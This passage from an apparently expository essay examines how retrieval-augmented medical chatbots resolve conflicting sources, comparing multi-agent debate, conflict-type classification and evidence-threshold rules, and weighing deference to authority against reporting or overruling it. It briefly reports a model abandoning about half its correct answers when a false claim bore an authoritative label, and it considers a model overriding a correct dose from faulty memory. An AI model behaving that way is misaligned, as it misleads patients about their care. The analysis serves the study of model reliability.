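Medical guidelines are a harder case because several can share the same error. Suppose four guidelines all follow one review, which is wrong on two of ten test questions, while a fifth relies on separate trials and is right on all ten. The four win every vote, so each scores 100% and gets a weight of 4, while the fifth scores 80% and gets a weight of 3. The method ranks the most accurate source last, and repeating the steps won't change that. Grouping the four guidelines first would help, but it would leave only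 two sources, with no third to break a tie. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that their method is harder to apply to specialised topics because there are fewer references to check against.

### Giving each document its own agent

A model can also ignore a correct document because more of the retrieved documents contradict it than support it. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this with the MADAM-RAG system, described in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*. Each retrieved document goes to its own agent, a copy of the model that sees only the question and that document. Another copy, the aggregator, compares the agents' answers and writes a summary with reasons. The agents read the summary and can keep or change their answers, for up to three rounds.

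The researchers compared this with the usual method of putting all the documents in one prompt. One test used documents with planted contradictions, and the other combined false documents, irrelevant documents and questions with several right answers. A response counted as correct only if it included every right answer and no wrong ones.

| Model | Planted contradictions: one prompt | Separate agents | Mixed test: one prompt | Separate agents |
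|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 27.3% | 43.1% | 32.6% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.5% | 57.7% | 20.6% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 21.0% | 38.5% | 25.0% | 28.0% |

Separate agents helped every model, but much less on the mixed test, which is closer to a real search. Accuracy also fell for every method as the researchers added more false documents. The questions covered general knowledge, and the models are now old.

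In medicine, this design would prevent a dozen textbooks from outweighing a single new trial that contradicts them. But it would also assign ten agents to ten pages that repeat one guideline. A better version might assign one agent to each body of evidence.

*BLUEmed* (You, Tran and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for finding clinical notes that contain a planted medical error. One agent reads material from the Mayo Clinic and the other from WebMD. If they disagree, each responds to the other's argument before a third model decides. The system was right about 69.1% of the 597 notes, whereas labelling every note as containing an error would have scored 52%. Using separate publishers doesn't guarantee separate evidence, since both websites probably follow many of the same American guidelines.

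### Matching the answer to the kind of conflict

Different conflicts call for different answers. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, collected 458 questions with real search results and had trained annotators sort them into five types:

| Type | Appropriate answer |
|---|---|
| No conflict | Answer directly, without hedging |
| Complementary information | Combine the partial answers |
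| Conflicting opinions or research | Summarise both sides neutrally |
| Outdated information | Prefer the newest source |
| Misinformation | Ignore the false source |

With an ordinary prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an appropriate answer to only 36.2% of the questions on which opinions or research conflicted, often presenting one side or strongly favouring it. The share of appropriate answers rose to 73.3% when the researchers had the model identify the type of conflict first. On questions without a conflict, where hedging is a common fault, the share fell slightly, from 78.4% to 74.7%.

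Across all the models, this method raised the share of appropriate answers by about 9 points. Telling the models the right type raised it by 24 points, so much of the remaining difficulty is in recognising the type. The best model recognised the type for 65.3% of the questions. Only five questions involved misinformation, too few to show how models handle false sources.

A simpler approach is to filter out documents that contradict the rest. In the test by Javadi and colleagues, choosing the least contradictory abstracts didn't improve answers. Even a filter that improved answers could be dangerous, because a document it removes may be the one reporting that earlier advice was wrong. In 1991, such a filter would probably have removed the CAST trial and kept the articles recommending flecainide.

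Chen took the opposite approach and gave the system a hand-built list, written in advance, of four known disputes about ME/CFS. When a question contains a phrase linked to one of them and the retrieved passages support different sides, the model must present both sides and name its sources. On questions about conflicts between guidelines, the system scored 92.5%, compared with 87.6% for the underlying model, Grok-4.20, without documents.

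Those scores came from a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, which also rated Chen's system higher over the whole test, at 95.3% to 91.1%. But three medical graduate students rated Grok alone slightly higher, at 94.1% to 93.6%, so the benefit is uncertain. Another problem is that the system moves the conflicting passages down the ranking when no linked phrase appears, so a patient who simply asked what treatment to try might never learn about the dispute.

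### Three policies for the answer

Once a chatbot has found a real conflict, it can state the authority's position, report the disagreement, or weigh the evidence and give its own conclusion.

A model can **state the authority's position**. This policy is predictable and easy to check, and the authority can correct a mistake for everyone at once. It is also usually accurate, and a model that departs from its source will add more errors than it removes unless it is very good at spotting wrong passages. A hospital could reasonably want all its chatbots to give the same advice as its protocols. Developers leave some room for this. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, lets users and developers override most of its guidelines. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models lets businesses restrict Claude to certain tasks and have it decline some questions.

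But the constitution doesn't allow a business to make Claude give users false information that could deceive them or endanger their health. It also rules out creating false impressions through "technically true statements". The sentence "The guideline recommends this drug" is true even if the drug is harmful, but most patients would take it as advice to use the drug.

**The model should report the disagreement and the certainty of each side.** Sometimes the evidence is unsettled, or the right choice depends on what the patient values. The US Preventive Services Task Force leaves the decision on aspirin to people aged 40 to 59 for this reason. Reporting both sides also keeps one model from pushing millions of people towards the same conclusion. The constitution warns about this "homogenization of views" and asks Claude to respect people's right to reach their own conclusions.

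The main risk of showing disagreement is false balance, where a weak position looks as credible as a strong one. Stating how certain each position is reduces this risk. Showing disagreement can also become an excuse for not answering, and the constitution treats deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy as a violation of honesty.

**One policy is to weigh the evidence and say so when it contradicts the authority.** Only this policy gives a user a clear, correct answer when the authority is wrong. The constitution supports it. It calls for confidence that matches the evidence, even when this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies", and for Claude to disagree with experts when there is good reason. Doctors' organisations do this too. When the CDC changed its page on autism, the president of the American Academy of Pediatrics publicly cited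 the studies that contradicted it.

Models don't always meet these aims. In the tests with planted errors, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up about half of its right answers when a false claim carried an authoritative label. Models can also depart from a source when they shouldn't, and a popular model that did so would spread its mistake as widely as a bad guideline does.

### Rules for overturning a consensus

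The third policy needs rules for when to depart from a source. *CLEAR* (Wang, Zhao and Chen, 2026) cites an analysis in which a model's memory conflicted with outside evidence in 19.2% of cases. The memory was right in 47.4% of those conflicts and the outside evidence in 52.6%, so a model that always trusted one or the other would have been wrong in about half of them.

Their system, CLEAR, answers each question three times: from memory, from a local collection of documents, and from a web search. If the first two answers agree and the web search contradicts them, the new evidence has to meet four conditions before it can change the answer:

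1. It directly addresses the question and the disagreement.
2. It comes from a credible and relevant source.
3. It explicitly supports the new conclusion.
4. It explains why the other conclusion is less appropriate.

A separate check applies when the system is about to keep its original answer despite a strong challenge. The system examines that answer again, and if the evidence doesn't settle the matter, it runs another search aimed at the specific disagreement.

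The results were mixed. With o3-mini, CLEAR raised the score on a set of patient cases from 71.3 to 82.4, compared with answering from memory. But on difficult health conversations, which the researchers graded by doctors' criteria, it lowered the score from 33.3% to 24.2%. The much smaller Qwen-3.5-9B improved from 66.6% to 73.7% on specialist exam questions. But GPT-4o ran the web searches, so some of that gain may have come from the stronger model. The exam questions also have accepted answers, so they can't test whether the rules work when the accepted answer is wrong.

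### The policies in three cases

A late guideline, a politically changed page and a model's own mistake test the policies in different ways.

| Case | State the authority's position | Report the disagreement | Weigh the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockings after a stroke, just after the 2009 trial | Recommends them | Gives the guideline and the trial | Advises against them |
| Vaccines and autism, after the CDC's change | Repeats the CDC's doubts | Gives the CDC's view and the research | Vaccines don't cause autism |
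| A drug's maximum daily dose, misremembered by the model (an invented case) | 30 mg, as in the reference | 30 mg, with a doubt about it | 20 mg, which is wrong |

In the first case, the guideline still recommended stockings that the new trial had found useless and sometimes harmful, so following it would have harmred some patients. Both other policies work here. The trial would have met all four of CLEAR's conditions, since it tested the treatment in the patients concerned and was far stronger than the evidence behind the guideline.

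The second policy is harder to apply to the CDC's page. A model that classed the dispute as conflicting research would summarise both sides neutrally, one that classed it as outdated information would prefer the CDC's newer text, and one that classed it as misinformation would ignore the page. If the answer also said how certain the evidence is on each side, readers would see how much stronger the evidence against a link is.

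This case also shows a weakness in CLEAR, which judges the quality of a web source partly by its authority and recency. The CDC's page would do well on both. Its effect on the answer would depend mainly on whether the model detected that the page gives no good reason to reject the earlier research.

In the last case, the reference correctly gives the drug's limit as 30 mg a day, but the model recalls 20 mg. If the model were allowed to overrule its sources, it could confidently replace the correct limit with the wrong one. The first policy avoids this error. Under the second, the user might worry unnecessarily but would still see the correct limit.

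One safeguard is to require the model to cite a document whenever it departs from a source, so that its memory alone can never overrule one. The model could still depart from the guideline on stockings by citing the trial, and from the CDC by citing any of dozens of studies, but it would have difficulty finding good support for a 20 mg limit. The model should also search for evidence against its own view, because a search that starts from a mistaken belief can return passages that seem to confirm it.

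With that safeguard, a chatbot could combine the three policies. It could give the authority's advice by default, add the opposing view when a real conflict remains, and depart from the authority only when it can cite stronger evidence. When it departs, it should still state the official position so that users can see what it rejected and ask a doctor about it. This approach doesn't help with errors that nobody has discovered, because there would be no evidence to cite.

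### How readers respond to disagreement

Little direct evidence shows how people respond when a medical chatbot tells them that experts disagree. The evaluations of the systems described here measured the answers, not what readers did with them. Cattan and colleagues decided in advance which kind of answer suited each conflict, then had a language model check whether the answers matched. The model agreed with human judgements on 89 of 100 sampled answers, but that agreement doesn't show that a neutral summary helps a patient choose well.

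Showing readers that sources disagree could prompt them to check an answer or ask a doctor, but it could also make them distrust sound advice or choose whichever side they already preferred. In the earlier experiment, random citations increased people's trust, which suggests that readers respond to the appearance of evidence as well as to its content. Listing citations for both sides might therefore make a weak position look respectable.

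A useful experiment would take questions that later trials have settled and show people only what was known before those trials. Some would see only the official advice, some both sides with certainty ratings, and some a conclusion that departed from the advice. Researchers could compare how often each group chose the treatment that turned out to be better. They should include questions on which the official advice was right, because a format that helps people reject bad advice could also lead them to reject good advice. They should also test doctors and patients separately, since doctors have more background knowledge for judging a certainty rating.
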